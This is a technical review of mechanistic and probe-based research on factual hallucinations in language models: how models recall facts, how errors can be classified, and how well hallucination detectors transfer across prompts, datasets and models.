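The sums run over the tokens of the name and over the attention heads. A is the weight a head gives to a token of the name, h is that token's hidden state from the previous layer, and W_V and W_O are matrices that determine what the head copies. The norm of a measures the size of the subject's contribution. In Llama's middle layers, this norm was large for both correct answers and associated errors, and consistently smaller for unassociated errors.

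Some earlier detectors treated strong attention to the subject as a sign that an answer is true. That works for errors about people the model knows little about, such as Brenda Johnston. But a model that wrongly says Obama was born in Chicago may attend to his name just as strongly as one that answers correctly.

Llama and Mistral rescale each hidden state before attention, which removes most differences in length. The shorter hidden states at unfamiliar names therefore probably don't fully explain the smaller contribution. The heads must also give these names less weight or have less to copy from them.

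### The upper layers pick out an answer

The subject's hidden state contains many possible answers. When attention extracted the final answer in GPT-2, it moved that answer to the top from an average rank of about 1,000th among the tokens suggested by the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues found at least one such extraction in 68% of the prompts, but in only 30% when they blocked attention to the subject.

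This leaves two places where recall can fail, and *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) reports evidence of both. Lower MLPs may add too little knowledge about the subject, or upper attention heads may fail to extract the right answer. A missing birthplace for Brenda Johnston fits the first failure. The Java Trench error could be an example of the second, since the model has the right ocean available. The evidence comes from simple prompts, and some of it relies on converting intermediate hidden states into words, which is only approximate in early layers.

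At the output, Cheang and colleagues measured entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

Entropy was low for correct answers and associated errors, because the model put most of its probability on a few names or dates linked to the subject. It was much higher for unassociated errors, where the model gave many names about the same probability.

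### How much the labels guarantee

Some of these differences follow from how Cheang and colleagues labelled the errors, as they acknowledge. An error counts as associated when blocking attention to the subject changes the output a lot, so associated errors are bound to show strong attention from the subject.

The difference in entropy is partly guaranteed too. Suppose there are 50 possible names, each a single token, and the model gives them equal probability when the subject is hidden from it. If it gives one name a probability of 0.8 in the normal run and divides the rest evenly, the entropy is 1.8 bits and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs is 0.54. If it gives that name only 0.1, the entropy is 5.5 bits and the divergence is 0.02. Selecting answers with a high divergence therefore tends to select answers with low entropy.

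Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, one layer at a time. Both interventions changed the output much more for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors. This support is only partly independent, although the researchers describe it as independent. Corrupting the name affects the next token through the same attention that the labels are based on, and corrupting the last token tends to change the output less when it was already spread out.

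| Measurement | Unassociated errors compared with correct answers | Does the labelling rule guarantee the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the name through attention | Smaller | Largely |
| Entropy of the output | Higher | Partly |
| Effect of corrupting the name or the last token | Smaller | Partly |
| Norm at the name | About 5% lower in Llama's middle layers | No |

The norm of the name's hidden states is the best independent evidence in the table. The labelling method blocks later tokens from reading the name but leaves those states unchanged, so the groups could have had equal norms. Their norms differ, which supports the view that unassociated errors begin with weak knowledge of the subject.

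The high threshold also makes associated errors resemble correct answers that depend strongly on the subject. Their similar norms are informative, but their similar attention and entropy are less so.

### Features that mark a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more specific sign that a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

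hidden state ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, or feature, and b is a constant list. Most of the strengths a are zero for any one hidden state, so a researcher can identify the features active on a given name.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown entities that did. Some features activated almost only on one group, across all four types of entity. One feature that marked unknown entities activated on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men".

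These features also affect recall. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the hidden state of a familiar name, the heads that normally extract facts attended less to the name. Adding the "known" direction had the opposite effect. This connects the first two steps of recall and may help explain why attention carries less information from the subject in unassociated errors. The effect was subtler in the 9-billion-parameter model.

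The same directions influence whether a chat model answers or refuses. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Because the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, the test shows that the direction can cause refusals but doesn't measure how strongly it normally does so. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

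Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer, and features for known entities suppress that default. When the researchers artificially activated "known answer" features, the model said that Michael Batkin, a person it did not know, played chess. The model can also invent an answer without intervention if it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

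A familiar name therefore doesn't guarantee that the model knows the fact. In the earlier example of the famous footballer's father, the footballer's name would be familiar, but the error is knowledge-absent. A detector based on name recognition could catch the Brenda Johnston error but would probably miss the errors about the footballer's father and the Java Trench.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict errors, as opposed to features that detect unfamiliar names. They compared right and wrong answers from chat models, excluding refusals, and read the hidden state after the question but before the answer. In Gemma 2B IT, an earlier model with 2 billion parameters, one feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

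This feature might track doubt about the particular fact, which would make it more useful than name recognition. But the researchers did not separate errors made despite knowing the answer from errors of ignorance, so the 0.73 could come entirely from errors of ignorance.

### When a stronger association wins

The steps above describe how a model retrieves an answer, but not why it retrieves a wrong one when it has the right one. Tong and colleagues explain such errors as a competition between associations learned in training. They call each association a key, because selecting it unlocks a particular answer. If each key reliably leads to its own answer, then the odds of the right answer are proportional to

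(prior of right key / prior of wrong key) × (fit of question to right key / fit of question to wrong key)

The prior is how common the association was in training, and the fit is how strongly the question's words go with it. Suppose the association with the Pacific is twice as common as the one with the Indian Ocean, but the words "Java Trench" fit the Indian Ocean three times as well. If we treat the product of prior and fit as the odds, the odds in favor of the Indian Ocean are ½ × 3 = 1.5, and the model answers correctly.

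The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt favours neither key, so it cannot explain the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected, where the question stayed the same and only the rest of the prompt changed. It needs a third ratio, for how well the surrounding prompt fits each key. If the truthful instruction favoured the Pacific by two to one, the odds would fall to 0.75 and the model would give the wrong answer. Nobody has measured these ratios for the Java Trench.

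Tong and colleagues tested the theory on questions about pairs of scientists, blanking out one keyword at a time as their detector does. They measured the change in preference between the two names:

effect = margin with the keyword − margin without it

The margin is the log-probability per token of the wrong name minus that of the right name. The average size of the effect was 0.45 for 454 wrong answers and 0.50 for 612 correct ones. In a separate test, the model also linked keywords more strongly to one candidate than the other, by similar amounts whether its answer was wrong or right.

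Strong dependence on a learned association is therefore not in itself a sign of error, which agrees with what Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors. Whether the associations point to the same answer matters more. Pairs of keywords pushed towards opposite answers in 19.3% of cases when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right. This difference fits the theory but is too small for conflict within a single pair of keywords to identify an error reliably.

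A training experiment gives more direct evidence. Tong and colleagues created 50 pairs of fictional people who shared four facts and differed on one. They then trained existing models on examples that linked a shared fact to one person more often than to the other. As the imbalance grew, the models' preference for the person seen more often with that fact also grew.

| Model family | Preference with equal exposure | Preference with the greatest imbalance |
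|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.564 |

Frequency in training can therefore cause a model to favour one answer, although the size of the effect varies widely. The researchers trained only the last four layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether frequency acts the same way through the early layers that add facts to the subject.

They also point out that a model can learn something false. Using separate knowledge checks and repeated answers, they classified 48% of errors on TriviaQA as wrong knowledge, 37% as missing knowledge and 11% as distraction by a competing association. Wrong knowledge would usually count as knowledge-absent under the six-answer check, because the model never gives the correct answer. Yet the model may be recalling something it has learned very well, so if wrong knowledge is this common, many knowledge-absent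 errors could have the internal signs of confident recall. The classification describes the main pattern in each error but doesn't establish its cause.

### Two signals that a probe can use

Luo and colleagues studied a different process, how a probe evaluates an answer after the model has written it. Their 12 models included two from the Qwen3 family, and their four question sets included HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

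Their main test is an attention knockout that uses the "exact question tokens", such as "South Carolina" and "capital", and a probe trained at a chosen layer.

1. Run the question and the model's answer through the model, and record whether the probe judges the answer right or wrong.
2. Repeat the run, but stop all later tokens from attending to the exact question tokens, from the first layer up to the probe's layer.
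3. Call the signal question-anchored if the probe's verdict changes, and answer-anchored if it doesn't.

Blocking random words of the question had a much smaller effect, so the change does not come simply from disturbing the input.

Two more tests support the distinction. In token patching, the researchers replaced the subject of each correctly answered question with one from another question but kept the original answer, so "Columbia" might follow a question about the capital of Connecticut. The probe's prediction changed much more often when the signal was question-anchored. In the answer-only test, they removed the question. Question-anchored predictions shifted substantially, while answer-anchored ones barely moved.

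Question-anchored signals were associated with popular subjects and more accurate answers, while answer-anchored signals were associated with obscure subjects. The original hidden states also predicted the type of signal, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama-3-8B on PopQA and 0.75 on TriviaQA. Luo and colleagues use that prediction to build detectors that handle the two signals differently.

These labels describe how a probe reads correctness, not why the model made an error, and they also apply to correct answers. The knockout resembles the intervention Cheang and colleagues used but measures something else.

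| | Cheang and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked information | The subject's name | The key words of the question, including the subject |
| Measured result | Change in the model's next-token probabilities | Change in a probe's verdict on a finished answer |
| Answers labelled | Wrong answers only | Right and wrong answers |
| Meaning of a large change | The answer depended on the subject | The probe's verdict depended on the question |

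An answer can be unassociated even though its signal is question-anchored. For example, "Portland" may hardly depend on Brenda Johnston's name, but a probe could still reject it because the name is unfamiliar.

Part of the link with accuracy may also have a simpler explanation. Suppose that hiding the question makes the probe label every answer as incorrect. Only its verdicts of "correct" would then change. If half of 1,000 answers are correct and the probe labels 80% of each half accurately, it labels 500 answers as correct, of which 400 are. Those 500 would all count as question-anchored and be 80% correct, while the other 500 would count as answer-anchored and be 20% correct, even if the probe used a single signal throughout.

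The same default could produce the results of token patching and the answer-only test, because both remove or replace the information that made the answer look right. A more direct check would be to compare question-anchored and answer-anchored signals only among answers that the probe originally classified as right. If the differences in accuracy and popularity remained, the default could not explain them.

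Luo and colleagues started with an analysis that doesn't use changed verdicts. They multiplied each attention weight by the effect that a small change in it would have on the probe's error. The results formed two peaks, one near zero and one much higher, which suggests two groups of answers. But this measure also approaches zero whenever the probe is confidently right, so the question isn't necessarily irrelevant to the answers in the lower peak.

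### What would settle the disagreement

Luo and colleagues find a usable question-anchored signal mostly for popular subjects, but Cheang and colleagues find that errors about those subjects are the hardest to detect. They can both be right if the question-anchored signal mainly reflects how strongly the model is recalling something.

For Llama-3-8B, 52% of answers about the most popular subjects were correct and 14% were associated errors. A probe that accepted every answer in these two groups would classify about 79% of them correctly (52/66). It would appear to have a useful signal but miss every associated error.

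Token patching does not rule this out. Replacing South Carolina with Connecticut breaks the association with Columbia, so signals of strong recall and of truth should both change. A harder test would keep Obama and Chicago but change "studied in" to "was born in". The statement would become false, but the association would remain strong. If the probe's output changed, the probe would have to be using more than the strength of the association.

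The most direct measurement would combine the two papers' methods. A researcher would take correct answers and associated errors about equally popular subjects, train a probe at the exact answer tokens, and compute its AUROC on new examples. Repeating the test with the question's key words blocked would show where the signal came from.

| AUROC with the question visible | AUROC with the question blocked | Likely explanation |
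|---|---|---|
| High | Much lower | The probe uses the question to judge whether the answer is true |
| High | Still high | The answer itself contains most of the useful evidence |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The probe has little information about truth for these subjects |

The test should include all answers, not just those with question-anchored signals. Keeping only answers whose verdict changed could remove errors the probe had already caught.

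Some of the apparent disagreement may also come from reading different tokens. Cheang and colleagues focus on the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its answer, while Luo and colleagues mainly study the answer itself. Token choice affected probes on Mistral-7b-instruct, which did better at the exact answer than at the end of the question.

Adding errors the model makes despite knowing the answer would make the test stricter, because the model gives both right and wrong answers about a subject such as the Java Trench, and the subject's popularity is the same for both. As in a transfer test, the comparison would also need correct answers given under the altered prompt.

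## Using errors made by another model

Collecting a model's knowledge-present errors takes a lot of work, because they are rare and finding them takes seven answers to each known question. Borrowing errors or a finished detector from another model would avoid this work, but "cross-model transfer" can mean three different tests. The table describes them for a researcher who works with both Mistral and Llama.

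| Test | The probe trains on | The researcher tests it on |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed errors | Mistral's hidden states as it reads wrong answers from elsewhere | Mistral's hidden states for its own answers |
| Reading another model's text | Mistral's hidden states for its own answers | Mistral's hidden states as it reads Llama's answers |
| Moved weights | Mistral's hidden states for its own answers | Llama's hidden states for its own answers |

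### Training on wrong answers from elsewhere

Many hallucination datasets are generic, meaning they pair each question with a right and a wrong answer from outside the tested model, regardless of what that model knows or would say. Simhi and colleagues built a generic dataset from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by giving a Mistral model each question with its correct answer and prompting it for an incorrect one. For example, it replaced "piano" with "trumpet" as the band leader Count Basie's main instrument. They then gave the tested model each question followed by one of the two answers, and trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden state at the answer's last token.

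The researchers compared this generic probe with one trained on the tested model's own knowledge-present errors and correct answers. Both probes had to separate that model's knowledge-present errors from its correct answers, using prompts that began with snowballing examples. The generic probe did worse on both sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues briefly report the same finding.

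The generic probe had no advantage on Mistral, even though Mistral had written the generic wrong answers. But Mistral wrote them after being shown the right answer and told to give a wrong one, which is very different from making a mistake. So the result shows only that wrong text from a model isn't enough to give a probe an advantage on that model.

The model produced the wrong answers in one training set but only read those in the other. The sets also differ in the kind of error they contain. The specific set includes only questions the model knows, while the generic set includes questions regardless of whether the model knows them, and the model does not know the answers to about three in ten of the TriviaQA questions. Because the experiment changes both things at once, its result can't be attributed to either one alone.

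Which model wrote an error could matter because a probe might detect improbable text rather than falsehood. Suppose Mistral gives "piano" a probability of 0.90 and "trumpet" 0.02. A probe can separate these answers by probability alone, without any information about truth. Now suppose Mistral itself answers "Pacific Ocean" to the Java Trench question, with a probability of 0.55. With greedy decoding, a model's own errors are rarely as improbable as "trumpet", so a probe that detects improbable text will miss many of them. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has shown that the generic probe works like this.

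Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, came closer to changing only which model wrote the text. They asked models for long, detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark which names, dates and citations had support. They then trained two probes for Mistral-Small-24B, one on its own text and one on text by Llama-3.1-8B. The probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.02.

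The borrowed errors in this experiment were another model's real mistakes, not wrong answers produced on request. Having a different model write the errors therefore seems to do little harm by itself, so the earlier failure more likely came from the kind of error or the artificial way the generic answers were produced. The comparison is loose because Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA adapters (small additions to the model's weights) along with the probe, and they did not sort the errors by kind. Borrowed text might work well for errors from ignorance and badly for knowledge-present errors.

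Training probes on four different sets of answers would separate the possible causes. The researcher would run all of the answers through Mistral and test every probe on errors that Mistral itself makes despite knowing the answer.

| Wrong answers used for training | Who made the error? | Does Mistral know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's knowledge-present errors | Mistral | Yes |
| Mistral's knowledge-absent errors | Mistral | No |
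| Llama's errors on questions Mistral knows | Llama | Yes |
| Llama's errors on questions Mistral does not know | Llama | No |

Comparing the two probes trained on Mistral's errors measures how well detection transfers between errors made despite knowing the answer and errors made from ignorance. Comparing Mistral's errors with Llama's on questions Mistral knows measures the effect of which model made the error, since Mistral's knowledge is the same in both cases. A fifth probe, trained on wrong answers produced on request for questions Mistral knows, would show how much it matters that the answers are artificial.

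### Warning before the answer

A detector that works before the model answers would let a program rephrase the question or look up the fact first. Such a detector cannot be trained on a generic dataset, because the dataset pairs each question with both a right and a wrong answer, and the hidden state at the end of the question is identical in both cases. A probe trained on that state would receive the same input with opposite labels and score exactly 0.5.

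A model's own answers avoid this problem, because each question has one answer and so one label. The early-warning probes that Simhi and colleagues trained in the snowballing setting worked for all three models. This is not very surprising, because the model computes the first token of its answer from the same hidden state that the probes read.

Another possible explanation is that some of the examples in the prompt mislead the model more than others. Each question followed three wrong examples drawn at random from a list of 20, so a probe could predict errors partly from the examples rather than from the question. Using the same three examples for every question would rule this out.

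The generic probe, trained on hidden states at the end of an answer, had accuracy at or below chance when applied at the end of the question. The change of position is partly responsible, because a probe trained at the end of Mistral's own answers also did poorly when moved to the question. That second probe reached 60–70% accuracy at some layers on TriviaQA but stayed low on Natural Questions. The change of position might therefore explain most of the generic probe's failure on Natural Questions, but something else must contribute on TriviaQA.

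Accuracy can understate the probe's performance in this test. Using hidden states from a different token can shift every score in the same direction, which can lower accuracy to 50% even if the probe still ranks the answers well. AUROC would show whether the probe has lost the signal or only needs a different threshold.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found that early warning also works on unsorted errors. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They tested it with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia, school mathematics and medical questions. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, this probe detected errors better before the answer than an ordinary linear probe did after it. Some of that success may come from recognising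 questions the model can't answer, which would not help with the Java Trench.

### How rarely two models slip on the same question

Another way to save work would be to reuse a list of questions that cause knowledge-present errors in one model. This would help only if other models made mistakes on the same questions. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = items in both sets ÷ items in at least one set

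Suppose two models both know the answers to the same ten questions. Under an altered prompt, one gets four wrong and the other gets three wrong, with one question in common. Between them, they miss 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 different questions, so the overlap is 1/6, or about 0.17. Dividing by all ten questions instead would give 0.10.

In their earlier paper, Simhi and colleagues compared knowledge-present errors among the questions both models know and found overlaps of 0.1 to 0.36. *HACK* reports overlaps of 0.09 to 0.16. The denominator in *HACK* is presumably the errors made by either model, as in the example and apparently in the earlier paper. *HACK* describes it as all questions outside the knowledge-absent group, but this can't be literally correct. The models get no more than about 6% of known TriviaQA questions wrong in these settings, so with that denominator the overlap on that dataset could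 not exceed about 0.07.

The higher figures in the earlier paper may come from the snowballing setting, which *HACK* leaves out of this comparison. Snowballing causes more errors, and larger sets of errors overlap more by chance.

The Jaccard overlap between two models' errors is smaller than the share of errors they have in common. If both models make the same number of errors and share a fraction s of them, the overlap is s/(2 − s). Overlaps of 0.09 to 0.16 then mean that 17–28% of one model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong. The overlap given earlier for two prompts with one model corresponds to 45–64%, so changing the model changes the set of errors more than changing the prompt does.

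The errors still overlap more than chance would predict. If each model independently got 5% of the shared questions wrong, the expected overlap would be 0.026, and at 12% it would be 0.064. Some questions seem to be hard for several models. However, the measure only compares which questions the models get wrong, so two models can overlap completely while giving different wrong answers.

The models are much more alike in what they know. The sets of questions they answer reliably have an overlap of about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. Gaps in one model's knowledge therefore can't explain most of the difference in the errors they make despite knowing the answer, and the comparison of those errors covers only knowledge the models share.

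A list of questions that another model got wrong would therefore make a poor test set, since the new model would answer most of them correctly. But we can't tell from the low overlap whether the errors look alike internally, because two models could get entirely different questions wrong and still show the same kind of internal pattern each time.

### One model reading another's text

A researcher can also give a finished answer to a second model and apply that model's own probe to its hidden states as it processes the text. This tests what can be detected about the text from those states, but it cannot show whether the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer contained any sign of the error.

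Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with LoRA adapters for each of five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B), using that model's long answers. They tested every probe on text from the other models. Most AUROCs were within 0.02–0.04 of those on text from the probe's own model, which were 0.87 to 0.90 on one of the test sets.

Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm true statements written by a larger one. Probes on larger models may also do better partly because their adapters have more trainable parameters.

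Errors in the labels limit how precise these scores can be. When the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, which probably produced many errors from ignorance. Models of similar size tend to be ignorant of the same obscure facts, so a model reading the text could catch some of these errors because the names are unfamiliar to it too.

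Mrykhin and Malykh repeated the exercise on TriviaQA with the three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally scored highest on answers from its own model, which they take as a sign that the model's own writing patterns help. But each model's answers form a different test set, and some sets may be easier. A fairer comparison uses different models to read the same model's answers. In that comparison, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best reader, even of answers by other models. The reader's size thus seems to matter more than whether it wrote the answer.

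Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use an "observer" model that reads a source passage, a question and another model's response, but writes nothing. A linear probe takes the observer's average hidden state over the response's tokens, from a layer near the middle of the model. They trained the probe on 15,090 responses from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not publicly available.

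With Qwen2.5-14B as the observer, the AUROC on a pooled test set was 0.894. For individual writer models, it averaged 0.857 and ranged from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama-2-13B-chat. The pooled score is higher because the writers' error rates range from 9% to 56%, so a probe can score better by detecting which model wrote a response. The same effect could inflate scores in any cross-model test that pools text from several models. Based on their controls, the researchers estimated that leaving a writer out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

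The probe also did better than asking the observer whether the response contained anything unsupported. Its AUROC was at least 0.166 higher for each of the four observers, although the researchers used a single prompt that they had not tuned.

These errors are statements that the supplied passage does not support. An observer can find them by comparing each statement with the passage, without recalling any facts, so the result has limited bearing on mistakes like the Java Trench one.

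### Moving a probe's weights to another model

Results are very different when a probe trained on one model is applied to another. *CHORD* includes a pilot study with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, whose hidden states are the same length, so a probe for one fits the others without conversion. The researchers trained three types of detector, including Azaria and Mitchell's, on answers to questions from seven benchmarks. *CHORD* reports strong AUROCs when the detectors were tested on the model they were trained on, but scores close to chance when they were tested on another.

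The main experiments confirm this on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. Detectors built with four existing methods averaged 0.50 to 0.52 when trained on two families and tested on the third. The same methods reached 0.64 to 0.68 when the model stayed the same and the benchmark changed, so they can learn something that carries over to new questions.

One should expect scores near 0.5 even if every model contains the same sign of falsehood. The 4,096 positions in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Training starts from random weights, and nothing makes position 17 in Llama correspond to position 17 in Qwen. If one shuffled the positions in all of a model's hidden states and rearranged its weights to match, the model would give exactly the same answers, but a probe trained before the shuffle would no longer work.

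For example, suppose wrong answers differ from correct ones by m = (3, 0) in one model and by m = (0, 3) in another. The weights w = (1, 0) detect errors well in the first model. In the second, w·m = 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0, so the AUROC is 0.5, although the weights (0, 1) would detect its errors just as well as w detects the first model's.

With round clouds of variance 1, as in the earlier toy case, the score depends on the angle between the probe and the direction that separates the answers:

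AUROC = Φ( d × cos θ / √2 )

Here d is the distance between the centres of the right and wrong answers, and θ is the angle between the two directions. If d is 3 and the directions match, the AUROC is 0.98. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically around ±1/√4,096, or ±0.016. That gives an AUROC of 0.51 or 0.49, depending on the sign. In a separate test on five pairs of models, *CHORD* reports 0.47 to 0.52 for raw hidden states.

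A near-chance score in this test is therefore almost no evidence that the models represent errors differently. A fairer test would run both models on the same ordinary text and fit a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's before applying the probe. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr and colleagues likewise expect a probe for one observer not to work on another because their hidden-state spaces are unaligned, but they did not test this.

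*CHORD* includes a comparison that doesn't depend on the order of the positions. It finds the ten answers closest to each answer in one model and counts how many are also among the ten closest in another. For raw hidden states, the two lists shared 3–11% of their answers, compared with 0.2% expected by chance among 5,000 answers, so the models are only slightly similar in which answers they place close together. Each model wrote its own answers, which would lower the overlap even if their hidden states worked the same way.

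*CHORD* introduces a detector that does much better, with an average AUROC of 0.80 on unseen model families, compared with 0.72 for the best method that needed no training. The detector uses relations between the hidden states at different tokens and layers, and it trains on several models while repeatedly treating one as unseen. So some information about errors can transfer between models if the detector has a suitable form. But the labels count an explicit "I don't know" as truthful, so part of the score could come from recognising refusals.

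A detector can also avoid the problem if its inputs are represented the same way for every model. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes GURI, a detector that uses the ten most probable tokens at each step of an answer, with their probabilities, instead of hidden states. GURI splits the text of every token with a common tokenizer and gives each piece a fixed random code, so the word "Pacific" has the same code whichever model produced it.

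Without retraining, GURI beat the new model's own confidence score in 17 of 18 transfers between Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B, across three question sets. This fits the view that mismatched coordinates cause much of the failure when detectors that use hidden states are moved between models. But sharing an input space isn't sufficient. An earlier detector used only probabilities, which also mean the same thing in every model, and it beat the confidence score in only 7 of the 18 transfers. Each transfer stayed within one dataset, so GURI may also have learned which words tend to appear in wrong answers to that dataset.

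### Cross-model results by kind of error

None of these five studies of reading or moved weights gives separate scores for errors made despite knowing the answer and errors made from ignorance. Their results therefore don't show whether detection transfers better between models for one kind than for the other. For reading, though, the figures on shared knowledge suggest what separate scores might show.

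"Knowledge-present" means that the model that made the error can reliably answer the question, but a second model's chance of noticing the error depends on whether the second model can answer it. On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B reliably answers 15,829 questions and Mistral-7B-v0.3 answers 15,493. Their Jaccard overlap is about 0.82, which means both models reliably answer roughly 14,100 of the same questions. The table also includes the same estimate for Natural Questions.

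| Questions | Share of Mistral's known questions that Llama also knows | Share of Mistral's unknown questions that Llama knows |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | about 91% | at most 22% |
| Natural Questions | about 78% | at most 10% |

If Mistral's knowledge-present errors are spread evenly over the questions it knows, Llama has the right answer for most of them. Llama has the right answer for few of Mistral's knowledge-absent errors, so it would have to detect the rest from other signs, such as an unfamiliar name. A second model of similar size might therefore help most with errors a model makes despite knowing the answer. However, Mistral may err more often on facts that Llama also knows less well, which would reduce this advantage.

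The model reading the answer should see it with the plain question, without the prompt that misled the model that wrote it, because that prompt could mislead the reader too. Generic data might suit this task. A model that knows where the Java Trench is and reads "Pacific Ocean" is in much the same position as one that knows Count Basie's instrument and reads "trumpet", because both know the right answer and are reading a wrong one that they did not write.

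## Ruling out explanations other than the kind of error

If a probe trained on errors from ignorance does badly on errors made despite knowledge, the reason may be that the two kinds leave different traces in the hidden states. The two sets of errors may also differ in topic, prompt, subject popularity, answer length or the model's certainty, and any of these differences alone can lower a detector's score.

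### What a change of dataset costs

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained detectors for LLaMA-2 7B on one dataset and tested them on another. In one, RAGTruth, the model answers questions, summarises news or describes a business, using material in the prompt. The other, SQuAD, contains questions about Wikipedia passages.

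| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD, after training or tuning on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP, which uses attention and MLP output | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The detectors' performance fell by 0.20 to 0.28 even though no one deliberately changed the kind of error. These errors are mostly about what the supplied text supports, so the figures don't apply directly to errors about facts a model recalls from memory.

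The RAGTruth scores also overstate how well the detectors identify hallucinations. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions but in only about half of the other responses. Labelling only the business descriptions as hallucinations, without using any information from the model, gave an AUROC of 0.71. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40 to 0.64. The business prompts contain JSON data, which a linear probe could recognise perfectly from the hidden states. A detector that had learned to recognise JSON would not detect hallucinations on SQuAD.

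In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found a different flaw in four of six popular datasets: the prompt already contains the answers to be judged. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on the wording of the answers reached 0.98. DRIFT, their own probe of how hidden states change between layers, reached 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's probe still reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, which has no answers in the prompt. The text-only control scored 0.77 there in the main results, so reading hidden states added about 0.14, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu elsewhere put the control near 0.50 for datasets of this type. On RAGTruth, the same two probes scored below 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that all methods fall between 0.43 and 0.57 on that dataset, but their results include a 0.39 and a 0.78.

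Any transfer test should include a text-only control. If a probe's score on the kind of error it was trained on comes from wording, its failure on the other kind is weak evidence about how the model represents errors.

### Topic, question form and prompt

If most of the errors a model makes from ignorance concern local geography, and most of those it makes despite knowing the answer concern science, a probe trained on the first group could learn to flag geography. It would then miss the science errors whether or not the model knew the answers.

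Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the questions alone predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly. They passed each question to a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to make this prediction. The encoder had no access to Llama and presumably stored few of the facts.

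| Test on the ParaRel dataset | Question-only classifier | Probe on Llama's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Same topics in training and test sets | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Different topics in training and test sets | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two columns as the part of the score that depends on the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Subtracting AUROCs doesn't separate the two parts exactly, but the first row shows that most of a good score can come from the question. The form of a question also matters, because a model can guess correctly half the time when there are two options. On HotpotQA, the probe's score fell from 0.81 to 0.73 after the researchers removed such questions.

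Probes can transfer poorly even between datasets on the same topic, so keeping the topic fixed is not enough to isolate the effect of the kind of error. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four medical datasets in *Readable but Not Controllable*. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, transfer between two sets of exam questions gave AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.82. Probes trained on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research papers, scored only 0.54 to 0.59 on the exams. One of the two PubMedQA sets contained just 89 errors, which may explain part of the loss. For three models specialised in medicine, transfer between exams gave only 0.47 to 0.65, but their probes were also weak on the exam set they were trained on, at 0.58 to 0.72.

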